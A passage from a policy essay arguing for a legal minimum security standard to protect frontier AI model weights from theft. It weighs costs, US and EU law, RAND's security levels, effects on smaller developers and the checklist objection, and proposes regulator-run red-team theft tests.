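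The second premise follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose better security would cost Saltmarsh $100 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost Saltmarsh $1 billion, the improvement is worth only $50 million to the company, so the company will not buy it. If the theft would also do $3 billion of harm to others, the improvement is worth $200 million in total. Competition makes this worse, because a company that pays for security its rivals skip has less to spend on research. Anthropic's explanation for changing its policy supports the premise, because the company said that it cannot afford some precautions alone. Large customers and the risk of embarrassment give companies reason to spend more on security, but neither pressure depends much on how much a theft would harm others.

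The third premise applies differently in America and Europe. The American state acts clearly leave the gap open, because a developer can lawfully promise little security. In Europe, the AI Office could find weak security inadequate under Article 55, so the law may already contain an unstated minimum. Opponents can reasonably ask legislators to wait for the Office's first decisions. But a developer who learns in 2028 that its security was inadequate may need years to rebuild it, and the weights could be stolen before then.

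Most of the remaining objections concern the fourth premise. One is that a capable state will steal the model anyway. RAND's interviewees disagreed so much about SL4 and SL5 that a legislator who required either could not be confident it would work. But a minimum does not have to stop everyone. SL3 addresses criminals and insiders, about whom the experts agreed much more. Stopping criminals matters because they might sell a stolen model to anyone.

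A higher level could also make states more selective about their targets. RAND's fourth class covers operations that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year, and the fifth covers its few top priorities. If a developer reached SL4, a state would probably have to use one of those few priority operations to steal from it. But RAND warns that states reuse tools they have already paid for, so an extra attack costs them less than outsiders assume. If legislators worry mainly about foreign intelligence services, an SL3 minimum would achieve only part of what they want.

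Smaller companies would find a minimum security standard harder to afford. A security programme that costs $30 million a year is 0.15% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, and 30% for one that earns $100 million. That could leave the frontier to a few large companies. The usual reply is that a stolen model is equally dangerous whether a large or small company lost it, so the minimum should depend on what the model can do. Most small developers would then be exempt. A small developer planning a model dangerous enough to be covered could rent space in a data centre that already met the requirements, or limit the model's capability to stay exempt. Either option would still put it at some disadvantage, and a government that wanted more competitors at the frontier might have to subsidise the rent.

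The hardest objection to answer is that a legal minimum turns security into a checklist. RAND itself warns that an overly prescriptive framework can distract a company from its particular weaknesses. Saltmarsh might buy every product on the SL3 list and pass its inspection, but still overlook a forgotten checkpoint. RAND also warns that under flexible frameworks, companies reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires.

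A legislator could reduce both dangers by specifying the result and leaving the methods open. The law would name the attackers that a developer must be able to stop, such as criminal syndicates and its own employees. The SL3 measures would be the normal way to comply, with substitutes allowed as in the EU's Code. The regulator could then choose a red team to try to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights and stored under the same protection. A company that had bought all the right products but set one up badly would probably fail this test, and would learn where the fault was before a thief could exploit it.
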